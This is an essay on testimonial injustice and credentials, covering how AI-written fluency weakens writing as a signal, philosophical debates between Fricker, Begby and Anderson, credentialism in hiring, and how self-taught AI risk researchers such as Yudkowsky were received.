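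Suppose that before AI, 80 percent of competent authors and 20 percent of incompetent ones wrote fluently. Fluency then had a likelihood ratio of 4, enough to raise a reader's estimate that an author was competent from 25 to 57 percent. If AI lifts the shares to 98 and 90 percent, the ratio falls to about 1.1, and the estimate rises only to 27 percent. A good researcher who writes poor English no longer looks incompetent, but a self-taught author who used to stand out by writing clearly has lost that advantage.

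Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) found signs of this change in *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, a study in *Science* of papers posted online before publication. More complex language went with a better chance of publication among papers written without AI, but with a worse chance among papers that showed signs of AI use. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied job applications on the website Freelancer.com. Before language models became common, employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers who tailored their applications to the job, but afterwards they were not. In their model of a market where written applications carry no information, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often.

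Gatekeepers who can no longer rely on the writing have a reason to consider the author's credentials instead. If authors with PhDs average 10 points more than those without, and AI-written text cuts the reliability of a reader's judgment from 0.5 to 0.2, the formula for statistical discrimination implies that the gap in expected quality between two papers that look equally good, one by an author with a PhD and one by an author without, grows from 5 points to 8. AI also increases the number of papers, which leaves less time to read each one and lowers the reliability further.

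The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, has moved partly in this direction. In October 2025 its computer science section stopped taking review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them, citing a flood of AI-written submissions. In January 2026 arXiv also stopped treating an email address from a university or similar institution as sufficient for first-time submitters. They now also need an earlier arXiv paper in the field, or else an established author who will vouch for them. This gives less weight to affiliation alone but doesn't help a self-taught author who knows nobody in the field.

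In mathematics, AI also helps authors without credentials show that their results are correct without a gatekeeper's approval. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model check their own results in Lean. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* lists requirements for a submission, such as compiling and using only the standard axioms, and an amateur's code can meet them as well as a professor's. Someone whose argument about AI risk exists only in prose can't offer a skeptical reader an equivalent check.

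## When reliance on credentials is prejudice

A reader who can't check an argument may fairly give some weight to its author's lack of a degree. Another reader may do the same because she looks down on people without degrees. Both may reach the same verdict on the same paper, so we can't tell from the verdict alone which of them is prejudiced.

Fricker treats the prejudice that concerns her most as a kind of stereotype. In her definition, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes in full, it is a widely held, disparaging association between a social group and some attribute. The association resists counter-evidence to some degree, typically through the fault of the people who hold it, and it does so because of "an ethically bad affective investment", meaning that they have a discreditable emotional reason for wanting to keep it.

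Relying on credentials can be prejudice even when credentials are associated with competence. Most self-taught people who write to physics professors about relativity may well be mistaken. A professor who believes this is still prejudiced if he refuses to notice the exceptions because he enjoys feeling superior.

Contempt for people without degrees can meet both conditions. Suppose a professor still calls a self-taught colleague an amateur after others have confirmed her results, because he spent six years on his doctorate and dislikes the thought that she didn't need one. He is resisting good evidence, and his motive is a bad one.

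But people often dismiss the uncredentialed without meeting both conditions. A mathematician who throws away unsolicited proofs of famous theorems has usually seen many bad ones. If he would read a proof that Lean had accepted, he isn't resisting evidence. A tired editor may ignore good evidence about a self-taught author because she wants to go home. She has judged badly but without a bad motive, so by Fricker's account her mistake is culpable but does the author no injustice.

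### Fricker's cases of professional standing

The philosopher who mistook a medical ethicist for a medic had no motive of this kind either. She had a false belief about his job, and would presumably have dropped it if he had corrected her. It would have been prejudice if he had told her he was an ethicist and she had still discounted his opinion because she thought nobody serious worked in a medical department.

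Fricker discusses another case, suggested to her by a scientist, in which the referees of a science journal have a dogmatic prejudice against a certain research method and give less credibility to anyone who uses it. She counts this as a testimonial injustice, although users of a method are hardly a social group in the usual sense. Her broader idea of prejudice therefore covers more than the stereotypes in her definition. It would also cover referees who refuse to take seriously any work done outside a university.

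She heard a third story from a philosopher of science. Most of the delegates at a large international conference were research scientists. They regarded the few philosophers of science there as out of touch with how scientists work, so they were likely to dismiss whatever a philosopher said as idle speculation. The philosophers presumably had doctorates, but these didn't help them because the scientists looked down on the philosophers' subject.

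Fricker accepts that these philosophers suffered real injustices. The anecdote alone doesn't establish this, since it includes nothing they said. If philosophers at earlier conferences had often misunderstood laboratory work, the scientists had some reason to expect little from the next philosopher. They would have been prejudiced if they still expected little after hearing one who plainly understood the work.

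### Incidental and systematic injustice

Fricker calls an injustice incidental if the prejudice behind it affects only a limited part of the victim's life. The referees' dislike of a method may damage careers and even hold back science, but it doesn't expose anyone to unfair treatment in court or in politics. The scientists' disdain for philosophers mattered only at the conference.

An injustice is systematic if it comes from what she calls a tracker prejudice, one that follows a person through many kinds of activity. Her main example is Tom Robinson, a black man tried for rape in Alabama in 1935 in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. His lawyer proves that the attacker led with his left fist, and Robinson's left arm is disabled. The white jurors find him guilty anyway. The prejudice that stops them from believing him also obstructs him in other areas of his life.

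Fricker points out that incidental injustices may still ruin someone's life if they happen repeatedly and affect a project that makes that life worth living. A self-taught researcher who has given twenty years to a subject could suffer this kind of harm even if people treat her well in the rest of her life.

Injustice towards people without degrees can be incidental or systematic. When academics ignore a well-paid programmer at a conference because he never went to university, the injustice, if there is one, is incidental. A warehouse worker may find that not having a degree counts against him when he applies for an office job, speaks at a public meeting or gives evidence in court. Hearers may also notice his accent, which Fricker thinks can greatly affect how much people believe a speaker. If a single prejudice about class causes all of this, the injustice is systematic. A degree requirement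 for one job isn't enough to show such a prejudice, since the employer may have a good reason for it.

### Begby's challenge

Fricker assumes that a prejudiced person usually handles evidence badly. The philosopher Endre Begby disputes this in his book *Prejudice* (2021), arguing that a prejudiced belief may be a reasonable response to the evidence a person has. In Cardiff University's *Prejudiced Belief*, he compares such beliefs to abandoned scientific theories. Most of those theories were false, but that doesn't settle whether scientists of the time were justified in believing them.

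The argument depends on an example that Fricker takes from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly. Solomon grows up in an isolated farming community and believes that women are much worse than men at abstract thinking. He has never met a woman who pursued it, the library's books on abstract subjects are all by men, and the men around him all agree. Fricker doesn't blame him. He then goes to university and studies with women who are clearly good at abstract thinking. Fricker says that if he doesn't change his mind, his belief is irrational and a prejudice.

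In an earlier article, *The Epistemology of Prejudice*, Begby replies that this would follow if Solomon believed that every woman was less able than every man, since one able woman would then refute him. But stereotypes are rarely so strict. They resemble statements such as "ducks lay eggs", which people accept although only female ducks do. Solomon more plausibly believes that women are less able on average, with a lot of overlap. He also knows that universities select able people, so he expects the women he meets there to be able, and meeting them gives him no clear reason to give up his belief.

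Begby's *Prejudice* describes another way a belief can survive counter-evidence, which he calls evidential preemption. According to McKenna's review, this happens when someone makes a claim and also warns the hearer not to trust the people who will deny it. For example, a professor might tell students that amateurs have nothing to offer and always complain of being ignored. When a self-taught researcher does complain, the students have been told to expect it. If they had good reason to trust the professor about amateurs, they presumably had good reason to trust the warning too.

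A numerical example shows how far this defense reaches. Suppose Solomon thinks that 30 percent of men and 10 percent of women can do university work, and that the university admits exactly the people who can. Meeting able women there is then no evidence against his belief. But if equal numbers of men and women apply, he should expect three men for every woman. Having ten women among his twenty classmates would be about 18 times more probable if the sexes were equally able than if he were right. He could suppose that the university favors women, but he would need a reason to think so. Begby himself accepts that Solomon couldn't rationally keep his belief after meeting enough intelligent women in places where nobody had selected them for intelligence.

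Begby's argument also defends Solomon's opinion of women in general much better than his treatment of any particular woman. Begby says the evidence requires Solomon to recognize the intelligence of the women he meets. The same holds for credentials. A hearer may believe that only 5 percent of self-taught researchers are competent. If one of them passes a check with a likelihood ratio of 200, the hearer should think this one has a 91 percent chance of being competent, even if her opinion of the others hardly changes. Someone who then objects that most of them are cranks can't appeal to Begby, because the dispute is now about this one researcher.

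### Replies to Begby

Some critics think Begby reaches his conclusion by redefining "prejudice". In *On Prejudice*, Vinten (2025) defends the usual account, which he traces to the psychologist Gordon Allport. Allport held that a hasty judgment becomes a prejudice only if the person can't correct it in light of new knowledge. Begby instead defines a prejudice as a negatively charged stereotype about a group, however the person came to believe it.

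This definition has odd results. Vinten reports the philosopher Jessie Munton's example of a doctor who observes that people in her patients' community typically die young. The doctor would seem to count as prejudiced, because she ascribes something bad to a group. Fricker's referees wouldn't count, because their target is a method, not a group. Allport's test gives more sensible answers in both cases and is easier to apply to credentials. Under his test, a hearer who starts with a low opinion of self-taught researchers isn't yet prejudiced, but becomes so if nothing those researchers do could improve that opinion.

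Napolitano (2023), in *Prejudice, generics, and resistance to evidence*, accepts much of Begby's argument but thinks he overlooks some of the evidence available to Solomon. Some generalizations describe how common a trait is, such as "American barns are red", which people say because most of them are. Others describe what explains a trait. People say "sea turtles are long-lived" even though the vast majority die young, because being sea turtles explains why the others live long. Napolitano thinks prejudices usually involve beliefs of the second kind. If Solomon thinks women are worse at abstract thinking because they are women, counting able women may not refute him, but he will also learn at university how long many academic subjects excluded women, which is evidence against his explanation.

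The distinction is useful for judging people without degrees. "Few people without degrees publish good research" may be true as a statement about numbers. "They can't do good research because nobody trained them" is an explanation, and a hearer can test it by finding out how a particular researcher learned the subject. If he taught himself from the textbooks doctoral students use and can solve the same problems, the explanation fails for him, however rare such people are. Vinten notes that Napolitano's argument doesn't rule out rational prejudice altogether, because somebody may never come across the relevant evidence.

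Begby asks whether a person's belief fits the evidence she has. McKenna worries that in a society where almost everyone has been misinformed, there is also something wrong with beliefs that fit the evidence but are mostly false. However, McKenna largely agrees with Begby about responsibility. In Begby's view, people whose prejudiced beliefs are justified don't deserve blame for the resulting harm, but they may still be liable for it. By that standard, an editor who reasonably rejected a self-taught author's paper and later learned that it was right might owe the author a correction without deserving blame.

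### "Is That Your True Rejection?"

Even someone who responds reasonably to evidence may be wrong about which evidence persuaded them. In his 2008 essay *Is That Your True Rejection?*, Yudkowsky describes people who hear his ideas about superintelligence and reply that he has no PhD. He suspects that they had already rejected the ideas immediately because they sounded like science fiction or the beliefs of a doomsday cult, and that when asked why, they searched for a justification and the missing degree was the first respectable one they found.

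He therefore predicts that a PhD would change nothing. The same people would say that plenty of people have PhDs, and would tell him to come back when he was famous in his field and had tenure. He guesses that for academic standing alone to make an average stranger believe something that sounds wrong to her, it would have to be something like a Nobel Prize, and even that might not be enough.

Yudkowsky's main example is Eric Drexler, who proposed building machines out of individual molecules. People asked Drexler for technical details or told him to come back with a PhD. He spent six years working out the details and earned a PhD for it under Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research. As far as Yudkowsky heard, the people who had asked for this didn't change their minds.

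The other examples come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works. Critics said it developed no code, so it backed a software project called OpenCog, but "nothing changes". They said Yudkowsky lacked academic credentials, so the institute made Professor Ben Goertzel its director of research, again with no effect. Only the support of famous people, such as the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, seemed to help.

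If meeting a person's demand doesn't change her mind, the lack of what she demanded was not her real reason for disbelief. That inference is sound, but the examples are weak evidence for it. Yudkowsky reports them himself, and he benefits if readers conclude that his missing degree was never the problem. He doesn't name the critics, say how many there were, or establish that those who asked for a professor were the ones who stayed unconvinced. Goertzel's appointment also gave the institute a credentialed employee without giving anyone a new reason to trust Yudkowsky's arguments.

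Readers of the essay suggested other innocent explanations. The economist Robin Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias, the blog where the essay was first discussed, that people may have more than one objection. A missing degree may be one of several things that lower a hearer's estimate, so getting the degree can raise her estimate without changing her verdict. Another reader said that chemists ignored Drexler's book because it didn't explain how to synthesize the structures it described. If so, they had a real objection to the work that a PhD didn't resolve.

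A third reader argued that a doctorate in science improves its holder's ideas, because students build careful models and then watch nine out of ten of them fail. "Come back when you have a PhD" might then mean "you will have stopped believing this by then", and somebody who still believed it would deserve more credence. If doctoral research makes half of the people with a wrong idea abandon it, but only a tenth of those with a right one, a right idea is 1.8 times as likely to be kept as a wrong one. Learning that somebody had kept an idea would then raise a hearer's estimate that it is right from 5 percent to about 9 percent. Drexler's critics may have made an adjustment of that size without anyone noticing. A graduate student in the same discussion doubted that doctorates help this much, because he spent most of his time writing software for a group of sociologists.

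Much later, a reader added that a PhD would stop persuading people if they realized the holder had got it only to persuade them. This makes sense if the degree is normally a sign of interest and ability, since someone who wanted it only to answer critics may have looked for the easiest place to get one.

### Whether hearers reject the speaker or the thesis

Yudkowsky thinks the critics objected mostly to the ideas and would have rejected them from almost anyone. In *A Tale of Two Injustices*, Davis (2021) provides terms for the difference between objecting to a speaker and objecting to what is said. In identity-based testimonial injustice, a hearer unfairly discounts a contribution because of who the speaker is. In content-based testimonial injustice, the hearer discounts it because she associates its subject with a group she looks down on.

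In one of Davis's cases, an undergraduate named Lina, the only woman and only student of color in her discussion group, suggests several times that the group look at page forty-five, but the others ignore her. Ten minutes later another student mentions the same page, and everyone turns to it. The suggestion was the same both times, so the group was presumably responding to who made it. In another case, a student who organizes a philosophy club objects only to Lina's topic, not to her as a speaker. He is delighted that she wants to give a talk, but when she tells him that it concerns women's influence on a philosophical tradition, he asks whether she has any other papers.

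A credential gives little protection against this second kind of injustice. Davis describes a doctor who tries to tell fellow doctors what he learned about fibromyalgia, a condition that causes chronic pain. One of them cuts him off, saying that the patients are women who want attention.

Yudkowsky's evidence allows the same comparisons. He says that people don't object to his lack of a PhD when he writes about human rationality, so the objection seems to depend on the topic. Drexler gained a credential while keeping the same thesis, and by Yudkowsky's account his critics were unmoved, which also suggests that they objected to the thesis. The help that the institute got from Thiel and Kurzweil suggests the opposite, because people took the same thesis more seriously once famous men supported it.

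Davis quotes the philosopher V. Denise James, who had a similar experience. James works on black feminist philosophy, and found that colleagues were less suspicious once she called herself a pragmatist and linked her work to John Dewey, a famous white philosopher. She was still bringing black feminist thought into the subject. So a respected name may lead people to consider ideas even when they object to the content.

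Rejecting a strange thesis is hardly an injustice in Davis's sense. She is concerned with topics that people associate with a social identity such as gender or race, perhaps because of their beliefs about who works on the topic, whose interests it serves, or how much intellect it requires. People may associate AI risk with science fiction fans and doomsday cults, which resembles the first of these reasons. But science fiction fans don't face the same prejudice throughout their lives. A hearer who dismisses a thesis because she associates it with them has a bad reason, and does at most an incidental injustice. If she dismisses it because it seems very improbable, she need not be prejudiced.

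The distinction still matters in practice. Hiding the name can help an author whose identity is the obstacle. Davis points out that it will probably fail when the obstacle is the content, which nobody can make anonymous.

### How prejudice and a low prior can look alike

Observers can much more easily see whether a hearer's opinion changes than why it changes. A hearer's behavior can therefore be good evidence that they resist counter-evidence, which is one half of Fricker's definition, but only indirect evidence of a bad motive.

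Asking for another credential each time one is supplied is a sign that a hearer is resisting the evidence, but a fair-minded hearer who starts with a low estimate will also keep asking. Suppose she gives a thesis a 0.1 percent chance of being true, and each credential is independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. A doctorate raises her estimate to 0.3 percent, so she asks for a professorship, which raises it to 0.9 percent. After six credentials, her estimate is 42 percent. A prejudiced hearer could ask for the same six and still give the thesis a 0.1 percent chance. In practice, the fair-minded hearer's estimate would rise more slowly, because credentials overlap and so aren't fully independent evidence.

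An observer can separate the two by asking for the hearer's estimate at each stage, preferably in advance. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay had worked in sales, where people call this finding the customer's true objection. The salesman asks, "What if I could provide you with X?" and sees whether the customer still cares about X. Similarly, a speaker can ask a hearer who objects to the speaker's lack of a PhD what she would think if several people with PhDs agreed with the speaker. If she says "I'd go from one in a thousand to three in a thousand", it's not worth getting a doctorate to persuade her, but she hasn't been evasive. Another reader warned that people often take such questions as manipulation, so a refusal to answer isn't strong evidence of prejudice.

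In a second pattern, someone's estimate stays the same even as better evidence about the work comes in. Boncompagni treats prejudice as a "hinge", Wittgenstein's term for something people hold fixed while they test other beliefs, and asks how it can keep a speaker's words from counting as evidence for the hearer at all. In terms of probability, the hearer acts as if everything the speaker offers had a likelihood ratio of 1.

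A reader who finds false arguments as convincing as true ones should not change her mind when she hears a convincing argument. Even a large change may go unnoticed. If she thinks a claim has a 0.1 percent chance of being true, evidence that is 20 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false raises her estimate to about 2 percent, and she will say "I don't believe it" both before and after. To find out whether she is resisting, an observer needs evidence that she can judge and has already agreed is strong, such as a benchmark result that other people have reproduced. If she accepts such a result as proof of a professor's ability but says that a self-taught programmer must have been lucky, her low initial estimate of the programmer's ability is a poor excuse, because the same result should multiply the odds of competence by about the same amount for both, unless luck or cheating is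 more likely in one case.

A reader may also count the credential twice, once while she reads and again when she reaches her verdict. In the earlier example, a reader gives a paper 70, the group averages are 60 and 50, and her reliability is 0.5. The table shows the mark after the formula for statistical discrimination is applied once, and after it is applied again to the result.

| Author | Mark with the name hidden | Credential counted once | Credential counted twice |
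|---|---|---|---|
| Has a PhD | 70 | 65 | 62.5 |
| Has no PhD | 70 | 60 | 55 |
| Gap | 0 | 5 | 7.5 |

Counting the credential once is correct if her averages are correct. She counts it twice if she reads an unclear step as a blunder because the author has no degree, gives the paper 60, and then marks it down again for the missing degree. An outsider who sees only the final gap of 7.5 points can't tell that she did this, because counting the credential once would produce the same gap if the two groups really differed by 15 points. Double counting may explain some of the gap between institutions that Uchida couldn't account for. The remedy is to write down a mark before looking at the name, and then adjust it once. People can make this mistake without contempt, so refusing the remedy is stronger evidence of prejudice than making the mistake.

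Finally, a hearer may apply her standard to only one side. She might call one self-taught person unqualified for warning of a danger, but call another refreshingly practical for dismissing it. People who worry about the danger can make the same mistake, by quoting a prizewinner who agrees with them but calling the prize irrelevant when another winner disagrees.

It is often fair to demand more evidence from one side than from the other. If a hearer thinks a claim has a 1 percent chance of being true, its supporters need evidence that is 99 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false to bring her to even odds, while its opponents need none to keep her at 1 percent. Claims also differ in how easily she can check them. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay used this to explain why nobody asks for his PhD when he writes about rationality. People can try the advice and see whether it works,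 which they can't do with a prediction about superintelligence.

A low prior can justify asking one side for more evidence in total, but not giving the same credential a different value on each side. If a hearer triples her odds on a claim because someone with a doctorate in machine learning supports it, she should cut them to about a third when someone with a similar doctorate denies it, unless she knows of some difference between the two, such as a conflict of interest. An observer can check whether she does this by asking her about two speakers who have the same training and have studied the question equally well but disagree.

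## Unequal access to credentials

When money affects who gets a credential, a hearer who has no prejudice and follows the evidence carefully can still end up listening mostly to people from well-off families. She can't observe competence, so she uses the credential as a proxy for it, but the credential also correlates with wealth, which has no bearing on the claim.

Suppose a research field could draw on 1,000 people from wealthy families and 1,000 from poor ones, with 200 competent people in each group. People from wealthy families are three times as likely to get a PhD, because fewer people from poor families can afford to live on a student's income. All the figures in the table are invented.

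| | Wealthy families | Poor families |
|---|---|---|
| Competent people with a PhD | 120 | 40 |
| Competent people without one | 80 | 160 |
| Incompetent people with a PhD | 40 | 8 |
| Incompetent people without one | 760 | 792 |
| Chance of competence with a PhD | 75% | 83% |
| Chance of competence without one | 10% | 17% |

Across both groups, 40 percent of competent people and 3 percent of the rest have a PhD, so the degree is good evidence of competence, with a likelihood ratio of about 13. But someone who listens only to people with PhDs misses 80 of the competent people from wealthy families and 160 of those from poor ones.

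A missing PhD is also weaker evidence against someone from a poor family. A hearer who knows a speaker's background should take this into account to be accurate. Doing so won't help the speaker much, since 17 percent is still a low estimate for someone who is competent.

The example depends on people being competent before they apply. If doctoral study makes them competent, those who can't afford it may know less, and a hearer who gives them less credence is right about them. They have still lost out, but because they missed the training, not because the hearer misjudged them.

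Kotzee, in *Education and Epistemic Injustice*, accepts that people often judge expertise by academic credentials and are right to do so. But he worries that if universities admit more members of privileged groups to a subject, the subject may come to seem meant for them, and some able people may then never apply.

### Anderson's markers of credibility

Fricker attributes testimonial injustice to a fault in the individual hearer. In *Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2012) argues that speakers can suffer an injustice even when no hearer is at fault. Hearers have to rely on markers of credibility, such as a degree or standard grammar, and doing so is often reasonable. But some groups get worse schooling than others, so fewer of their members have these markers. Reasonable hearers will then believe them less, across many conversations.

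In Anderson's example, a speaker gives an opinion on a question that calls for educated judgment, and the hearer discounts it because her grammar is non-standard. In their society, grammar does indicate education. The hearer could explain his reasoning to the speaker, who might even judge others by the same rule. Anderson thinks the speaker still suffers an injustice, because her society denied her a fair chance of an education, which leaves her less chance to contribute what she knows.

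If the hearer in this example gives the speaker as much credence as his evidence supports, she has no credibility deficit. The unfairness lies in how little evidence of her competence she has to show him. Not being believed is a further loss, though a critic could say that the only injustice here is in schooling. It can also make that injustice last longer, since people whose complaints about bad schools are dismissed will struggle to get the schools improved. According to *Towards a Capabilities-Based Conception of Distributive Epistemic Justice*, Fricker has come to welcome an approach based on fair distribution as a complement to her own.

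Anderson describes two other innocent habits that can exclude people. Members of a group tend to trust one another more than outsiders, and they come to interpret the world in similar ways, so outsiders make less sense to them. These habits do little harm if groups mix as equals, but if groups live and work apart and one of them fills the universities and courts, the others find it hard to get a hearing there. Anderson therefore recommends integration, or "comprehensive intergroup association on terms of equality". Schlüter (2021), in *Resisting Epistemic Injustices*, objects that Anderson underrates separate spaces, where people ignored by the dominant group have often developed ideas that it couldn't yet understand.

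Christman (2012), in *Comments on Elizabeth Anderson, “Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions”*, agrees that institutions have to change, but argues that new rules fail without the support of the people who must follow them. His example is affirmative action in the United States, where many white people didn't share the motivation for the policy and resisted it. He adds that rules people can't accept may also lack legitimacy. A university that tells its hiring committees to consider applicants without doctorates will probably hire few of them if the members think such applicants aren't serious. Madva (2019), in *The Inevitability of Aiming for Virtue*, similarly argues that individuals and institutions can't improve independently of each other.

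Christman also points out that when people say nobody understands them, others may not be able to tell at first whether they have a real grievance or are pleading for special treatment. He is writing about experiences that a society has no words for yet, but something similar is true of neglected theories. If a theory's supporters had no access to universities, that may explain why nobody has examined it, but it doesn't make the theory more likely to be true.

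The water crisis in Flint, Michigan, shows what people without markers of credibility may have to do to be believed. Doan (2018), in *Resisting Structural Epistemic Injustice*, reports that officials disregarded thousands of complaints about rashes and diseases linked to foul, discolored tap water. Residents ran their own tests and worked with academics, whose findings state agencies would accept more readily. Doan took part in related campaigns in Detroit, so he isn't a neutral source, and officials could reasonably want laboratory results before concluding that the water contained lead. But residents didn't need credentials to see that their water was discolored, so their lack of credentials was no reason to ignore what they had seen.

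### Where American professors trained

Wapman, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention*, traced the doctorates of tenure-track faculty at every American university that grants PhDs, from 2011 to 2020. About 239,000 of these professors had trained in the United States. According to a chart caption that Inside Higher Ed reproduces, eight universities trained a fifth of them, an average of about 6,000 each, while the 308 universities that produced the fewest professors trained another fifth, or about 155 each. Times Higher Education's *US universities rarely hire below their level of prestige* (2022) adds that universities seldom hire people with doctorates from less prestigious ones.

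Canada has a similar pattern in at least one field. *An analysis of doctoral prestige and faculty composition in Canadian mechanical engineering programs* (Lievers, Goggins and Arsenault, 2026) examined more than 1,100 faculty members and found that 22 percent of institutions had trained 78 percent of them.

These figures don't establish that the hiring was unfair. Large universities train more PhDs, so they would supply more professors even if every graduate had the same chance of a post. Daniel Larremore, who led the American study, told Rini that a meritocratic system would also produce centers of excellence that train more of the faculty. He suggested controlled trials of hiring, like those researchers have run on peer review.

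A university's prestige rank is also not enough to show that its graduates are more competent. Wapman and colleagues define prestige by how well a university places its graduates at other prestigious universities, so the rank summarizes past hiring decisions. If hiring committees have overrated some universities for decades, those universities will rank highly for that reason.

The country where a professor trained also matters. Greenfield and Bur (2023) report in *The Influence of Institutional Prestige in Faculty Hiring* that professors who trained outside the United States, Canada and Britain leave the profession at a much higher rate than those who trained in the United States. Some may leave because of visa problems, better offers at home or unwelcoming colleagues. A hearer who treats a current American post as a mark of competence will count their departure against them, even if they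 left for one of these reasons.

Prestigious departments might produce more research because they hire more capable people, or because they give people better working conditions. The same person would probably publish more with less teaching and more assistants, so someone who compares two publication lists can't tell how much of the difference comes from ability.

If working conditions explain much of the difference in how much researchers publish, a researcher outside a university who has published half as much as a professor may be just as able. But someone judging a claim mainly wants to know whether it is true, and good working conditions may also make a researcher's claims more likely to be true, for instance because colleagues catch mistakes.

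### The argument against credentialism

Parr and Theofilopoulou's argument concerns employers who hire or promote people on the basis of educational qualifications, a practice they call credentialism. On the view they oppose, an employer may choose whoever would do the job best, because everyone benefits from a more productive economy. They quote Anderson, in an earlier article, defending it. She argues that people who didn't know their own talents would want the best performers in every job, since all of them would be customers. Parr and Theofilopoulou reply with an argument that has roughly six premises:

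1. Employers sometimes have to accept extra costs to avoid excluding people for no good reason. The Greek police required a height of at least 1.70 meters, which kept out many women, while Hong Kong's required 1.63. Greece could have designed its equipment and jobs for shorter people.
2. Saving money isn't always a good enough reason to exclude people either. An employer wrongs Amy, a disabled applicant, if he rejects her only to avoid the modest cost of software she needs.
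3. Degree requirements often exclude people in similar ways. Investment banks and consulting firms typically want a degree in any subject, then teach new employees the work.
4. Employers could often include people without degrees at a reasonable cost, perhaps with a few months of close supervision. This isn't true of surgery.
5. Most people without degrees aren't responsible for lacking one in a way that would justify shutting them out. Some sensibly avoided debt, and others grew up believing that university wasn't for people like them.
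6. Lacking a degree affects how others treat a person in many areas of life, as gender and disability do.

Some argue that requiring a degree can be wrongful discrimination, even if the employer has no contempt for anyone. Employers may still select people for their skills, and the state could pay for the extra training.

The third premise is the most open to challenge. An employer might say that graduates tend to be more disciplined, and that he can't interview everyone. Parr and Theofilopoulou accept that a degree may indicate such traits, but they regard screening by degree as another way of saving money, which doesn't always justify excluding people. The weak correlation between education level and job performance supports their view, because it suggests that employers would lose little by dropping the requirement. But Amy can do the job as soon as she has the software, whereas nobody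 knows in advance whether a trainee will learn the job.

To support the sixth premise, Parr and Theofilopoulou use a test from the philosopher Sophia Moreau. Part of the test is whether a group has less power and authority than others in many settings. People without degrees clearly do, but on technical questions this may be partly because they know less on average, which isn't a sign of mistreatment. Parr and Theofilopoulou also mention the stereotype that people without degrees are lazy or irresponsible, which is better evidence for the premise.

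### From hiring to believing

An employer who hires someone without a degree can pay to train her, and she may then do the job well, but a hearer can't make a claim true by spending money. If a patient, wanting to be fair to a self-taught adviser, trusts her dosage more than the evidence supports, he risks his health and she knows no more than before. So the premises about accepting extra costs give a hearer no reason to believe anyone more than the evidence supports.

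They do apply to attention, which, like a job, is scarce and can be given out as the hearer chooses. An editor who opens only submissions from university addresses acts much like the bank that requires a degree in any subject. She could hide the addresses, or ask every author for a short sample of work. Here too, only a reasonable effort is required. She can spare ten minutes to find out whether a proof passes a computer check, but she has no duty to spend a year learning a stranger's private theory.

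In hiring, whether a person is responsible for lacking a degree helps decide who should bear the burden of not having one. But when a hearer is deciding what to believe, the reason a speaker has no degree matters only if it is evidence about her competence.

### Two speakers without a PhD

Suppose Nora and Helen each predict how far a river will flood. Neither has a PhD, and their arguments look equally good. Nora wanted to do a doctorate but had to support her parents, while Helen could have afforded one but decided against it. Someone who knows only that neither has a PhD should trust their predictions equally.

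If she learns why Nora and Helen don't have PhDs, she may estimate their competence differently. Suppose she started by giving each a 25 percent chance of being competent. If lack of money stops competent and incompetent people from getting a PhD equally often, Nora's missing PhD is no evidence about her competence, and the estimate stays at 25 percent. The estimate for Helen depends on how often competent and incompetent people turn down a PhD they could afford. If 20 percent of competent people and 40 percent of incompetent people do, it falls to 14 percent. If those percentages are reversed, perhaps because competent people get more interesting offers, it rises to 40 percent.

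Both women also missed whatever a doctorate would have taught them, which should lower both estimates unless they learned it elsewhere. Nora may have had less time to learn it, and if so, the hearer should trust her prediction less, however unfair her circumstances were.

The hearer usually can't verify such reasons, but she doesn't need to if she can test the work. If both women's flood models pass a check with a likelihood ratio of 200, Nora's chance of being competent rises to about 99 percent, and Helen's to between 97 and 99 percent.

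Nora suffers the injustice that Anderson describes if her society could reasonably have made a doctorate affordable for her. A hearer who gives her 25 percent hasn't wronged her, but she has still lost credibility because she lacked money. Helen has no such complaint, because she gave up a marker she could have had. A hearer who dismisses them both because she despises people without degrees does them the same wrong, whatever their reasons for not having a PhD.

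Helen's choice may have been less free than it looks. Parr and Theofilopoulou imagine a young woman who decides not to go to university after her family has always told her that higher education isn't for women. If Helen grew up like that, she is much closer to Nora's position than you would expect from her bank balance.

Parr and Theofilopoulou accept that some people freely choose not to get a degree. They don't think this justifies degree requirements, which would mostly burden people who never had a fair chance to get one, and they think it unwise to let employers assess each applicant's upbringing. An editor has similar reasons to read both women's papers without asking about their families' finances. Helen's paper is then considered too, although the practice exists mainly for people like Nora.

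## Self-taught and non-academic AI risk researchers

Yudkowsky is the best-known AI risk researcher without a degree. DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of a New York Times profile, reports that he left school after eighth grade because of chronic health problems and taught himself computer science. His reason for leaving puts him closer to Nora, who couldn't do a doctorate, than to Helen, who chose not to, but it has no bearing on whether he is right about AI.

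Hearers might believe a professor more than Yudkowsky without underrating Yudkowsky. Suppose the evidence supports 40 percent confidence in a claim when a self-taught researcher makes it and 55 percent when a professor does. A hearer with those levels of confidence trusts the researcher less but doesn't underrate him. A hearer with 25 percent confidence when the researcher makes the claim and 40 percent when the professor does underrates both, although the gap is still 15 points. So these researchers faced a credibility deficit if hearers gave them less credence than their work supported at the time.

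### Karnofsky's assessment of the Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, looked at it several times. GiveWell (2010) thought AI carried enormous risks and called it a shame that many people laughed off discussion of them, but didn't consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors.

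GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky interviewed the institute's staff the next year. According to his published notes (Karnofsky, 2011), he told them that his own intuitions mattered little because he knew so little about AI. He therefore looked at how better-informed people responded to the institute's arguments. The famous ones mostly ignored the arguments, and the ones he knew personally mostly disagreed with them.

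He asked for "impressive" achievements, such as patents, commercially viable inventions, and publications in a more relevant field than philosophy. He didn't think the institute's mission required any of these, but he reasoned that people with rare insight should be able to turn some of it into achievements that outsiders recognize.

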